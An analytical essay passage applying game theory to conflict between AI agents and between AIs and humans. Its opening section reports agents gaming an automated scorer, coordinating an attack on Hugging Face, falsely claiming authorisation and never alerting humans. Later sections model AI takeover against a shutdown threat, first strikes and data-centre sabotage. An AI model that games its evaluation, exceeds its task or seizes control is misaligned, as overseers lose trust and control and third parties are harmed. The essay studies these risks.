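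OpenAI had meant the agents to work in isolation. Many had impossible tasks, and some of these agents started looking for ways to get a passing score anyway. On 8 July, one agent began leaving messages where others could find them. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages on this improvised board. About 1,200 agents had used the board by 13 July, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

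Those totals understate the board's influence, because many of the 1,200 agents were not active during the attack. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack started, more than 90% soon joined the attack. Participation stood at about 20% until one agent confirmed that a first step had worked, and within hours nearly all the agents were taking part.

A chain of tipping points would produce such a jump, but the agents' stated reasons point to other causes as well. METR had AI systems label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing several reasons for each. They labelled 97 as looking for information about how the automated scorer worked, 25 as following an assignment from another agent, and 21 as wanting to help or repay their peers. One agent that recognised the attack as outside its task reasoned, "However task impossible,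 peers doing it. We should continue." For most of the others, the news that the attack might help them get a passing score may have mattered more than how many agents were already involved.

Chassang sees the incident as a case of ideas spreading, since there is no sign that the agents made full copies of themselves. The agent that founded the board wrongly believed that the scorer would read transcripts to check how each agent had reached its answer. It passed this belief on to a successor, which organised hundreds of other agents to get around a check that OpenAI had never put in place.

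The agents also developed norms for dealing with one another, which protected their joint work much better than they protected Hugging Face. They used "hold" and "veto" messages to protect shared projects, and some gave up their own chance of success to get information for the rest. METR noticed no free riding of the kind that undermines costly punishment. When one agent asked the board for permission to email the owner of a private dataset, another vetoed the idea as manipulation of a real person, and the first complied. The norms sometimes failed, as when an agent allowed only about 40 seconds for objections. According to ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*, OpenAI also found agents that falsely claimed authorisation.

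Some agents refused to take part in the attack. TechRadar's *OpenAI reveals more on Hugging Face AI hack incident* quotes one that called it "clearly unethical" and added, "We won't." METR found that ethical concerns only rarely limited what agents did. Its search of the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did. In the farming model's terms, the refusers were altruists but not enforcers, because the agents that joined faced no penalty and kept helping one another. Chassang proposes training agents to recognise and report misconduct as well as to avoid it.

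The incident is useful evidence about a population of agents that comes mostly from one developer, but much weaker evidence about independent agents that each control their own resources. About 95% of the agents were instances of a single research model, and most of the rest, perhaps all, were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol. Copies of one model tend to make similar choices, so 700 agents joining should count as far fewer than 700 independent decisions.

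The agents also had unusually good reasons to cooperate. They had the same goal, and a trick that one found could help all the others, whereas two grid agents compete for the same stored power. Their training may also have encouraged cooperation. OpenAI says it lets models delegate work to other agents in some of its training and evaluation samples, and a researcher told METR that the agents had learned to collaborate in certain cases.

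The threat of later retaliation could do little to deter the agents, because they owned nothing that Hugging Face could take and each was on a limited run. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, but METR studied only ones that had used the board. METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the many transcripts, and that model made errors in the analysis and was one of those that had joined the attack.

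## Mutual deterrence and the advantage of striking first

Unlike the agents that attacked Hugging Face, which owned nothing their victim could take in return, two grid agents each own something the other could take. So far, their restraint has depended on the victim being able to respond to a seizure. If A can drain B's batteries and also permanently lock B out of its own control system, B cannot respond.

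An agent that seizes something risks retaliation from the victim and the loss of cooperation from other agents, who may, for example, refuse to trade with it. Deterrence relies on fear of the victim's retaliation, so it can work between parties that have nothing to offer each other. The United States and the Soviet Union traded little during the Cold War, but each knew that the other could destroy its cities. Deterrence fails if the victim cannot respond, whereas third parties can refuse to trade with the attacker even after the victim has been disabled.

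### When one seizure can settle the matter

A decisive seizure leaves the victim permanently unable to retaliate. Let *p* be the chance that an attempt is decisive. The seizer gets 5 in the first week, as before. If the seizure was decisive, it goes on getting 5 every week. If not, both agents seize from then on and get 1 each. A later week is therefore worth 5*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 4*p*, on average. Restraint is at least as good when

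3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ(1 + 4*p*)/(1 − δ), which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/(2(1 − *p*)).

At *p* = 0 this is the threshold of 0.5 from the original game. At *p* = 0.2 the agents need a δ of at least 0.625. Once *p* reaches 0.5, no amount of patience is enough. Each week after a seizure is worth at least 3 on average, as much as a week of restraint, and the seizer has also gained 2 in the first week.

Beyond that point, patience makes an agent more dangerous. In the earlier examples, a patient agent was safer because it would lose future benefits by seizing resources. When a seizure is likely to secure those benefits instead, a patient agent has more to gain from it than an impatient one. At *p* = 0.6, seizing beats restraint by 2.4 if δ is 0.5 and by 5.6 if δ is 0.9.

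In military strategy, a first-strike advantage is the benefit of attacking before the other side does. A side has second-strike capability if it can absorb an attack and still retaliate, which in this example means keeping *p* low. The nuclear powers put missiles on submarines to preserve this capability, because an attacker cannot destroy submarines it cannot find.

Harsher retaliation can compensate for a higher *p*. If a surviving victim could hold the seizer to −5 a week instead of 1, the condition would become δ ≥ 0.2/(1 − *p*), and patient agents could sustain restraint until *p* reached 0.8. But even after losing its batteries, the victim would have to be willing to keep retaliating, however much that harmed it.

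Poor attribution makes the problem worse. If a surviving victim traces the seizure only with probability *q*, and otherwise carries on as before, restraint requires δ ≥ 1/((1 − *p*)(1 + *q*)). With *q* = 0.5, no level of patience is enough once *p* reaches one third.

### The fear of being second

The condition on δ shows when A would leave alone a neighbour that it trusted completely. A also has to consider that B might strike first. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling described a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun to investigate a noise and meets an armed burglar. Both might prefer that the burglar simply leave, but each may shoot because he expects the other to. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

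The grid example shows how much trust restraint requires. Suppose that δ is 0.9, that restraint lasts if both agents hold back this week, and that neither seizure is decisive if both strike at once. At *p* = 0.4, lasting restraint is worth 30 to A and striking a restrained neighbour is worth 28.4, so A prefers to hold back if B does too. But if B strikes, A gets only 5.4 by holding back, compared with 10 by striking. A therefore does better to strike unless it thinks B is at least 74% likely to hold back.

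| Chance that a seizure is decisive (*p*) | Smallest δ if the victim traces every seizure | Smallest δ if it traces half | Trust needed at δ = 0.9, with every seizure traced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 6% |
| 0.1 | 0.56 | 0.74 | 13% |
| 0.2 | 0.63 | 0.83 | 24% |
| 0.3 | 0.71 | 0.95 | 42% |
| 0.4 | 0.83 | none below 1 | 74% |
| 0.5 | none below 1 | none below 1 | no amount is enough |

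Small doubts can add up to a reason to strike first. Suppose A sees a 15% chance that B is aggressive and will attack regardless of what A does. With *p* = 0.4, that alone would not make A strike. But if A also sees a 15% chance that B is peaceful but will attack out of fear, A's confidence that B will hold back falls from 85% to 70%, and A strikes. B can reason the same way about A, so two peaceful agents may fight because neither can rule out that the other is frightened.

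*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about an AI and the humans who can shut it down. If taking control would leave the AI no worse off than cooperating, no peaceful equilibrium exists, because either the AI attacks or the humans foresee the attack and shut it down first. In the paper's example, the AI earns one unit per period, has a discount factor of 0.99 and faces a 1% chance of shutdown each period. Cooperation is then worth about 50 units and a takeover is worth 99 minus the AI's losses from it, so the AI takes over if those losses are below about 49.

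Saklakov assumes that takeover always succeeds, which is the most dangerous case. If failure meant immediate shutdown, even an attempt with no other downside would have to succeed at least 51% of the time to be worthwhile. He also assumes that the AI pursues only its own stream of rewards. He points out that an AI whose goals counted harm to humans as a large loss would have no reason to attack.

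### What makes a seizure decisive

AI agents may be able to attack faster than anyone can respond. If A can break into B's control system and change every password within a minute, human operators who check the logs once an hour cannot respond in time. B could automate its retaliation, which would lower *p*, but a faulty sensor might then start a conflict before anyone had checked the sensor.

Software attacks also raise *p* when one flaw exposes many systems at once. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that attackers have a strong advantage over defenders of critical infrastructure in cyberspace. It adds that large data centres hold most AI computing power, which makes them obvious targets. An attacker could disable a data centre's cooling or the power plant that supplies it. Burying the computers would protect them from missiles but not from hackers or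 disloyal staff, and construction would take three to five times as long.

An agent can lower *p* by spreading what it would need to retaliate across several sites. Suppose an attacker has a 90% chance of disabling any one site, and a single surviving site is enough to strike back. If the sites fail independently, the chance of disabling all of them is 59% with five sites, 48% with seven and 35% with ten. Ten sites would bring the smallest δ down to 0.77.

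Copies of one AI agent may not fail independently, because a flaw that lets an attacker into one copy probably lets it into the rest. If all ten share the flaw, *p* stays at 90%. Backups help only if they preserve some means of retaliating. A copy of B that survives on a rented server but has lost the batteries and the control system cannot retaliate. B also has to convince A that the surviving sites exist, preferably without revealing where they are.

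Better intelligence gathering can undo these precautions. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that advanced AI might locate nuclear submarines and mobile missile launchers, so even a second-strike capability that has lasted for decades may not be permanent.

### Why agents might fight over something they could share

A fight usually destroys part of what the sides are fighting over. Suppose two agents both want a reserve of 10 units of power, and fighting would destroy 2 units and leave the rest to the winner. If each has an even chance of winning, each expects 4 units from a fight. Both do better with any peaceful division that gives each more than 4 units.

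Fearon (1995) and fellow political scientist Robert Powell (2006) used this observation to ask why wars happen at all. Goldstein applies their bargaining account to AI systems and humanity, focusing on disagreement about who would win and changes in relative power.

Two agents can fail to find a deal they both accept if they disagree about who would win a fight. Suppose A and B are dividing 10 units, and a fight would leave 8 for the winner. If A puts its own chance of winning at 70% and B puts its own at 60%, A expects 5.6 units from a fight and B expects 4.8. No division of the 10 units can give both what they expect from fighting, because that would take 10.4. They could try to resolve the disagreement by comparing what they know, but each would gain by exaggerating its strength. With software weapons, an agent can also lose an advantage by proving it has one. If A proved that it could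 enter B's control system, B would find the flaw and repair it.

Goldstein expects such disagreement to be unusually common between humans and AI systems. Nobody knows how to convert a score on a capability test into a chance of winning a conflict, and there are no past wars between humans and AI to learn from. AI systems may also analyse evidence differently from people, and many people may refuse to believe that an AI could win. These last two reasons apply less to two AI agents, especially if they run on the same model. But such agents would still have no record of earlier fights, and each would know things about its own tools that the other didn't.

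### Agents that grow at different speeds

Agents that agree about their odds of winning may still fight if they expect those odds to change. Suppose the reserve holds 10 units in each of three winters. The winner of a fight gets the whole reserve for every remaining winter, minus the fifth that fighting destroys. The agents are equally strong now, but before the second winter A will receive an upgrade that gives it a 90% chance of winning.

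If B attacks now, it expects half of 24 units, or 12. If it waits, a later fight would be worth only 1.6 units to it over the last two winters, so A won't need to offer it more than that in those winters. Even if A handed over this winter's entire reserve, B would end up with only 11.6 units, so it does better to attack.

An equal division every winter would give each agent 15 units. Both prefer this to fighting, but A would have no reason to keep to it after the upgrade. Political scientists call an attack by someone in B's position preventive war. Goldstein's examples include Israel's 1981 bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor, which was meant to stop Iraq from acquiring nuclear weapons.

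A slower change leaves more room for a deal. If A's chance of winning rose to 70% in the second winter and 90% only in the third, waiting would be worth 4.8 units to B. A could then prevent an attack by giving B 7.2 units in the first winter. Goldstein cites a similar result by Fearon, who found that rational parties may be able to avoid fighting by bargaining as power shifts continuously.

Goldstein expects AI capabilities to grow with computing power and data, sometimes in sudden jumps, and faster still if AI systems improve themselves. He recommends limiting that growth. A more modest remedy for the grid agents would be to give them equivalent upgrades at the same time, so that attacking now never looks better to B than waiting.

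Some bargains change the balance of power. If two agents divide a computing cluster, the one with the larger share may improve faster and then demand more. Dividing a store of coal carries less of this risk, because a share of the coal doesn't make either agent much better at taking the rest. Goldstein sees the same risk in disputes over whether an AI may improve itself and whether humans may keep an off switch, because a concession on either point weakens the side that makes it.

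### When a disaster would hit everyone

In the May 2026 draft of *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan argues that fear of catastrophe restrains nuclear powers but would not restrain competitors racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do all the cognitive work that people do. In his model, the first of two competitors to deploy AGI (the leader) bears a cost *I*. If the AGI is safe, which has probability π, the leader wins a prize *V* and the follower gets a share *S* of it. Otherwise there is a catastrophe and each loses *D*.

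Deploying first gives an expected payoff of (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*, and following gives *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*. The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)*D*, is the same in both, so deploying first is better whenever *V* exceeds *I*/((1 − 2*S*)π).

In Tan's nuclear standoff, a side that waits avoids the disaster altogether. If π now stands for the chance that a first strike succeeds, striking is better than waiting only when *V* exceeds (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/π. This threshold rises with *D*.

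With π = 0.5, *I* = 10, *D* = 1,000 and *S* = 0, the prize must exceed 1,020 to justify a nuclear first strike but only 20 to justify deploying AGI before a rival does. If the prize is 500, deploying first has an expected payoff of −260 and following has one of −500, so each competitor would rather deploy first even though it expects a loss. Tan calls the range of prizes between 20 and 1,020 the "suicide region", and it grows as the catastrophe gets worse.

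The result depends heavily on the assumption that if one competitor waits, the other will deploy. If both waited, both would get 0, which is better than −260. If a competitor expects −260 from deploying whatever its rival does, it should wait when it thinks its rival is at least 48% likely to wait too. If *D* rises to 10,000, the required confidence falls to about 5%, so a worse catastrophe makes restraint easier. Tan notes Abraham, Kavner and Moon's (2025) finding that cooperation could be stable when the players choose before the race begins, and limits his own claim to races already under way.

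His distinction is still useful for other conflicts between AI agents. If an attack on B's grid risks retaliation against A alone, A can avoid the danger by holding back. If the two grids are so closely connected that any attack could black out both, holding back protects A from its own mistakes but not from B's.

Tan proposes penalizing whoever deploys an unsafe system and sharing the prize. The shares have to be nearly equal. In the example, the follower would need a guaranteed 49.5% to delay deployment until the expected benefits to both competitors outweighed the risks. Monitoring a rival's progress can calm the early stages of the race, but it may cause a sprint at the end, when a competitor that is behind learns it is about to lose.

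### Sabotage as deterrence between states

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that states, unlike Tan's follower, can stop a leader by sabotaging its AI project before it is finished. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. In this standoff, a state would not try to gain dominance through AI because it would expect its rivals to disable the project.

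The methods form an escalation ladder. A state could begin by spying on the project and then secretly corrupt its training data, software or chips. If that failed, it could openly attack the data centre's cooling or power supply, then bomb the data centre, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues believe sabotage is easy enough that the leading AI powers are already in this position. To keep the situation stable, they want states to make the steps of the ladder clear to one another, build data centres far from cities, and allow inspections that distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services.

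The comparison with nuclear deterrence is imperfect because a state in this scheme threatens to attack before its rival has done any harm, rather than to retaliate after an attack. In the grid example, this would be a standing threat of preventive war. This threat can prevent a war only if both sides recognise the same limit and the threatened state would rather stop than fight.

Secret sabotage is also a poor warning. Training an AI can go wrong for many innocent reasons, which Hendrycks and colleagues count as an advantage because it hides the saboteur. But a state that blames a programming error for its failed training run has not learned that its rivals will stop it. It might also blame a rival for a real programming error and retaliate, like the firms in Green and Porter's model that start a price war after a fall in demand.

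Other researchers doubt that winning the race would bring the dominance the scheme is meant to prevent. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, question whether the first state with AGI could completely dominate the others. They consider carefully designed deterrence a possible alternative to racing, alongside cooperation. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, point out that such a state would have to reduce the harm it expected from retaliation to a tolerable level, which would require many difficult technical conditions to hold at once. They also note that researchers disagree widely about how likely preventive war is, and place Hendrycks and colleagues among those who rate it most likely. Even if dominance is unlikely, a state might attack because it wrongly believed its rival was about to achieve it.

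Part of the scheme could apply to AI agents. If agent B can disable a computing cluster that agent A is building to overpower it, A has less reason to build it. But a state that lost its data centres would still have its army and nuclear weapons, whereas an AI agent may run on the same hardware it would need for retaliation. If B can stop A's growth, it may therefore also be able to eliminate A. The standoff would be safer if each agent's new projects were easy to disable but its existing means of retaliation were not.

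### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in all. The seven scenarios included a struggle over resources, a threat to a regime's survival and fear of a first strike.

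On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both models acted at the same time. They picked from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The prompts described these options in words, without numbering them by severity. Occasionally the simulation replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one, and only that model was told that this was an accident.

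| Share of games in which the model | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| made nuclear signals or went further | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| used tactical nuclear weapons or went further | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| threatened a strategic nuclear attack or went further | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

Gemini chose all-out war once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because an accident escalated a choice that was already extreme. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing. The mildest action any of them took was a return to the starting position, which made up 6.9% of choices. Payne also reports that threats provoked escalation more often than they produced compliance, and that conflicts escalated faster when both sides found each other credible.

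GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Against other models, it lost all four games without a deadline but won six of the eight with one. In one game with a deadline, it showed restraint for 18 turns and then launched a broad nuclear campaign, which an accident turned into all-out war. Gemini had just predicted that GPT-5.2 would avoid nuclear weapons because it had so often done less than it threatened. The deadlines seem to have undermined restraint much as a known last round undermined cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, but they belonged to particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed.

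The results don't show that language models would treat real weapons this way. The models were playing a role in a game that one side could win outright, and most games ended that way. An agent that expects to lose everything on the final turn has little reason to hold back, and its choice harmed nobody. The sample was also only 21 games, and newer models may behave differently. But the models never made concessions, which is harder to dismiss because deterrence requires the threatened side to consider backing down.

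The models' signals were often misleading. When the stakes were low, Claude's actions matched its signals 84% of the time, which made it look reliable. Once a crisis had reached the nuclear level, however, Claude usually went further than it had announced, so an opponent that relied on its earlier record would have been unprepared.

### Showing restraint

To calm a frightened neighbour, an agent therefore needs a signal that an aggressive agent would not copy. Patell and Guest examine this problem for the United States, whose rivals may fear that it will use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They compare four kinds of costly signal, which differ in when the sender bears the cost and whether its later behaviour affects that cost.

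| Signal | When the sender pays | Example for grid agent A |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, if it breaks its word | A makes a public promise and would lose its reputation by seizing |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | A gives away a week's surplus power |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | A agrees to fund a monitoring station every year |
| Reducible cost | Now, but it can recover the money by keeping its word | A leaves a deposit with a third party |

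Sunk and instalment costs are weak evidence of peaceful intentions. An aggressive agent that is about to become dominant has even more reason than a peaceful one to avoid an early attack, so it will accept the same costs and seize later. Tying hands and reducible costs can reduce what the sender gains by seizing, but only if they are large enough. Losing its reputation, for example, may matter little to an agent that no longer needs anyone's cooperation.

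The deposit needed to deter A from seizing is easy to calculate. With δ = 0.9, restraint is worth 30 to A, while seizing is worth 32 if *p* is 0.5 and 42.8 if *p* is 0.8. A must therefore stand to lose a deposit worth at least 2 in the first case and at least 12.8 in the second, which is more than four weeks of its income from restraint. If an upgrade later makes A much richer or more likely to win, a deposit that seemed large enough may become too small to deter it.

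The deposit must also remain at risk for as long as A could seize, because if A gets it back on a fixed date, A can wait until then to seize. Patell and Guest suggest that a state could keep computer chips in a foreign jurisdiction and use them remotely, knowing that the hosts could confiscate or destroy them if the state attacked. An aggressive state might try to recapture the chips, but it would have to attack the hosts and its main victim at the same time.

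Intentions can change as well. A government can lose an election, and an operator can replace a peaceful agent with a different model, so B needs assurance about A's successors too. Patell and Guest therefore also consider ways to remove the option of attacking, such as weapons that work only in response to aggression. Such weapons are speculative, and B would have to verify that A had no others.

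Signals can help without removing all doubt. In the grid example with *p* = 0.4, B will hold back if it is at least 74% confident that A will too, so a deposit or public promise that raised its confidence from 70% to 80% would stop it from striking first. Patell and Guest similarly argue that states may be unsure whether AI can bring dominance at all, and that a state's fears may need to be eased only until it has caught up.

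## Why strong agents might spare a party that cannot retaliate

Threats and deposits protect B only if someone can penalize A for a seizure. Suppose the batteries belong instead to a small town that cannot get into A's control system and makes nothing A wants to buy, so it can neither retaliate nor hurt A with a boycott. A might still leave the batteries alone if taking them would change how other powerful agents treat A or one another.

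Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, argues that AI agents would spare humans for this reason even if human labour had lost all its value. He wants people to give capable AIs the right to earn wages, own property and make contracts, so that AIs come to depend on the same system that protects human owners. His argument has four premises:

1. Every AI agent may one day be weak or obsolete itself.
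2. Other agents would treat the robbery of humans as a precedent, a sign that nobody's property is safe.
3. The loss of security would cost the robbers more than they took.
4. No single agent, and no bloc that acts as one, is strong enough to do without the others.

If all four conditions hold, secure property is a focal point that protects humans even if no AI likes them, fears them or trades with them. Assadi thinks this would restrain even an AI that cared only about making paperclips, because the AI could work, invest and buy paperclips with the proceeds.

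An example shows how the first two premises depend on each other. Suppose A has a 5% chance each week of becoming obsolete, after which it would live on savings that yield 1 unit a week. With δ = 0.9, that future income is worth about 3.1 to A today. If robbing the town raises the chance that someone will later take A's savings by *m*, A expects to lose 3.1*m* and holds back if its share of the loot is worth less than that. The threshold is 3.1 if *m* is 1, but only 0.31 if *m* is 0.1. A more patient agent, with δ = 0.99, has more to lose because the savings are worth 83 today. But with δ = 0.9 and a weekly risk of obsolescence of only 0.1%, they are worth 0.09, so A has almost no reason to care about the precedent.

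### What insecure property costs

Assadi's main thought experiment is about Alaska, where property outside federal ownership is worth roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and they would win any war that followed. Assadi thinks they refrain partly because they care about Alaskans, but mainly because every other owner would wonder who was next. Seizing the property would bring each American outside Alaska only about $3,000. American households own well over $100 trillion, so a 1% fall in their wealth would wipe out the gain.

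Assadi's historical example is War Communism, the Bolsheviks' policy from 1918 to 1921 of nationalising industry without compensation, requisitioning peasants' crops and suppressing private trade. In episode 48 of the podcast AXRP, he tells Daniel Filan that industrial output fell by 80%, the grain harvest by 40%, and the population of Moscow and what is now St Petersburg by almost 60%. Russia was also recovering from a world war and fighting a civil war, so the policy can't account for the whole collapse.

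A bigger problem with the comparison is that the Bolsheviks robbed people whose work they needed. A peasant who expects to lose his grain will plant less, but people who live off rents have no work to cut back. The land reforms in East Asia after the Second World War are closer to what Assadi has in mind. Governments in Japan, South Korea and Taiwan made landlords sell most of their farmland for much less than it was worth, and passed the land on to tenants. All three economies then grew quickly for decades, with heavy private investment. The landlords received some payment and kept their other property, so this was far from total expropriation. Still, it suggests that a society can take a great deal from idle owners without frightening everyone else.

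### Whether the useless can be singled out

Filan's main objection in the AXRP interview is that strong agents could distinguish between those who do useful work and those who don't. If they robbed only the second group, a working agent would have no new reason to worry about its own future.

Assadi replies that newer models will eventually overtake today's useful agents, which will still own what they have saved. They will then be in the humans' position, under a rule they helped to establish. This argument requires AI progress to continue after humans become obsolete. It also requires old agents to remain distinct from new ones, since an agent that can keep upgrading itself has less to fear. Assadi suggests that if agents can upgrade themselves, humans might be upgradable too. Filan thinks upgrading humans would be harder, because engineers can design an AI to be easy to upgrade but have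 to take existing human brains as they are.

For the precedent argument to work, the agent must also expect to keep existing after a better model replaces it. If its operator will delete it at that point, the precedent can't harm it later. Assadi's proposal to let AIs own property and refuse work would change this, but the argument has little force for agents without those rights.

His second reply concerns agents too capable ever to become obsolete. They might still depend on weaker agents, which could stop working or demand higher wages after seeing humans robbed. In Filan's example, the strongest agents do 60% of all work, weaker agents do 40% and humans do none. If human property yields a tenth of total output, the strongest agents would gain nothing by seizing it if the weaker ones then withheld a quarter of their work. Filan points out that the strongest agents could seize the weaker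 ones' computers and run more copies of themselves, whereas conquering Alaska would not give other Americans more copies of themselves. Assadi answers that computers are easier to wreck than land, so cornered agents could destroy their own hardware and leave nothing to take. That threat would protect the weaker agents, but it would protect humans only if the weaker agents saw the humans' fate as a sign of their own.

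Strong AIs might not spare humans if their norms protected all AIs but no humans, regardless of what either could do. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns that superhuman AI could wipe out humanity, makes this objection in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*. People don't think a farmer is a thief for taking a hen's eggs, and AIs could likewise respect one another's property while taking ours, without seeing a contradiction. An obsolete AI would still be protected under these norms, so the prospect of obsolescence would give it no reason to protect humans.

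Assadi doubts that agents would settle on that line, because the world can split in many other ways, including into rival coalitions that each contain humans and AIs, and most natural divisions never lead to war. He thinks the line between humans and AIs would stand out most if humans denied AIs all rights, as the line between masters and slaves did in Haiti, whose first ruler after independence ordered the remaining French killed in 1804. But "AIs only" does well on the earlier tests for a usable line, because it is fairly sharp and easy to see, and people's treatment of animals provides a precedent.

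### Animals and ice cream sellers

MIRI adds that humans never respected the property of dodos. According to Assadi, this was because people cannot explain an offer to an animal. He cites the researcher Katja Grace's point that ants could do useful jobs such as cleaning pipes if they understood instructions and payment. Humans do understand trade, so he expects AIs to include them in it at whatever level humans can manage. He says Amazon doesn't rob an ice cream seller on a beach, even though the seller may not understand its corporate structure or software.

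But the ice cream seller is a poor guide to a world without a higher authority. If Amazon's managers took his ice cream, he could call the police, and the courts would side with him. The example shows that property can be secure despite great differences in sophistication when a government protects both sides.

Filan took the animal comparison further in the AXRP interview. Pigs may not understand trade, but they have something like a wish not to be killed. If people feared precedents, they might spare pigs in the hope that future AIs would spare humans, but most people don't spare pigs. Assadi answered that pigs do not themselves observe any norm against killing, and that most people have never thought about what might succeed them, whereas AIs will know that newer AIs are coming. Filan's impression was that most people who work on AI risk eat meat, although a larger share of them are vegetarian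 than in the general population. This is anecdotal, but thinking about being the weaker party has apparently not led most of these people to spare animals.

### Conquered peoples

MIRI also points out that, until fairly recently, people often ignored the property rights of other cultures. Assadi replies that conquerors rarely took everything. Some Indian royal houses kept their lands through British rule and lost them only in 1948, and the Aztec royal family joined the Spanish nobility. But he told AXRP that the Spanish kept the Aztec family on because this made Mexico easier to govern. They therefore spared the family because it was useful, rather than because they feared setting a precedent.

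Tasmania is the clearest case Assadi accepts of total expropriation that benefited the expropriators. Rising seas cut the island off from Australia about 12,000 years ago, and by the time Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had much simpler technology than the newcomers. Colonists killed many Tasmanians in a short war and moved most of the survivors to a smaller island, where most died of disease and other causes. Assadi attributes this outcome to the enormous gap in technology, the lack of any Tasmanian authority to negotiate with, and the fact that the two peoples had never shared a system of property.

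His account is imprecise in places. He calls the Tasmanians basically extinct, apart from one community of mixed descent, but thousands of people in Tasmania today identify as Aboriginal. And the colonial government's agent, George Augustus Robinson, did negotiate with the surviving groups in the early 1830s and persuaded them to leave, so they lost their land even though they could talk to the colonists.

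The Cherokees are a harder case for Assadi because they had much of what he recommends. They had treaties with the United States and had adopted American-style farming and government. Settlers invaded their land anyway, and the federal government took it and forced them west under President Andrew Jackson's removal policy. Assadi considers this unjust and also irrational, because other tribes learned that American promises were worthless and later wars became more costly.

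He may be right about those costs, but they came from peoples who could still fight. The government's seizure of the Cherokees' land did not make the settlers' own land titles less secure, and the same was true for colonists in Tasmania. These are the cases most like AIs robbing humans, and in neither did the robbers come to fear that they would take one another's property.

The Cherokee case also shows how a few violators can start a wider collapse of restraint. Filan imagined that each AI has a 0.5% chance of starting to take human property, and that once one does, the others have less reason to hold back. With 200 independent agents, the chance that at least one starts is 63%. Assadi suggested that AIs might police one another, as the United States should have policed its settlers. Someone would then have to spend resources protecting people who could offer nothing in return.

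### Taking a little at a time

Assadi's argument is about total expropriation, and he is less reassuring about smaller losses. Before Jackson, President Thomas Jefferson sought to push tribes into modern farming, which needed less land, and then obtain most of the land they no longer needed. Assadi described this to AXRP as a semi-coerced sale that might have left a tribe with about a tenth of its land. He thought it economically rational but did not claim it was just. He also expects some owners to lose property in future wars and revolutions.

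Taxation could achieve much the same result without a war. Governments already tax wages, rents and inheritances at different rates, and a worker who sees a new tax on rents doesn't conclude that the government will soon take everything. A levy of 5% a year on idle wealth that would otherwise grow by 3% leaves about 11% of the original after a century, though no single year's levy would look like a confiscation.

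MIRI imagines a city where the law gives mice most of the property and lets them make the big decisions. It would be easy to predict that the humans would take over, but hard to predict when or how.

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, consider the opposite danger, that governments might tax AIs that cannot vote so heavily that their property rights became worthless. They note that governments rarely do this to foreign companies or to residents who aren't citizens, because it would destroy the benefits of dealing with them. Because this reason depends on the taxpayer producing something, it would not protect humans who only owned things.

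### Peace through trade

Salib and Goldstein also want AIs to have the right to own property, make contracts and sue, but their argument relies on humans having something to sell. They treat humans and AIs as two players in the original grid game, with the payoffs multiplied by 1,000 and every attack meant to be decisive. Each side gets 3,000 if neither attacks, 5,000 if it alone attacks and 1,000 if both attack.

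They argue that a right not to be switched off would be too weak. It would work mainly by transferring value from humans to AIs, so humans would always be tempted to withdraw it. It would also fail if the payoffs changed slightly. Suppose a lone attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000. Humans would have to give AIs at least 1,000 to make obedience as good as rebellion. That would leave humans with at most 2,999, less than the 3,000 they would get by leaving AIs alone.

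Contracts can make both sides better off. A contract not to attack would be useless, because no court would survive the attack to enforce it, but courts could enforce ordinary exchanges, such as computing power for a vaccine. In the model, each exchange gives each side a payoff of 3, and the exchanges continue until someone attacks. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has earned 5,001, more than it could have gained by attacking.

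That calculation ignores discounting, which Salib and Goldstein say would in general only increase the number of exchanges needed. But discounting can make cooperation impossible. If δ is the discount factor from one exchange to the next, an endless series of exchanges is worth 3/(1 − δ), which exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. At δ = 0.9995, trade becomes worth more than attacking after 3,583 exchanges, but at δ = 0.999, all future trade is worth only 3,000 and attacking is better. If an exchange takes place once a day, a δ of 0.9994 means valuing next year at about 80% of this one. A patient agent could meet that condition, and more frequent or more valuable trade would make it easier to meet.

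Even then, each side will attack if it expects the other to. As Salib and Goldstein recognise, trade turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. An agent needs to be only 17% confident that the other will not attack if trade is worth 10,000 to each side, but 99.9% confident if it is worth 5,001. Salib and Goldstein see law as a way to create this confidence, because it gives both sides a shared expectation of peace.

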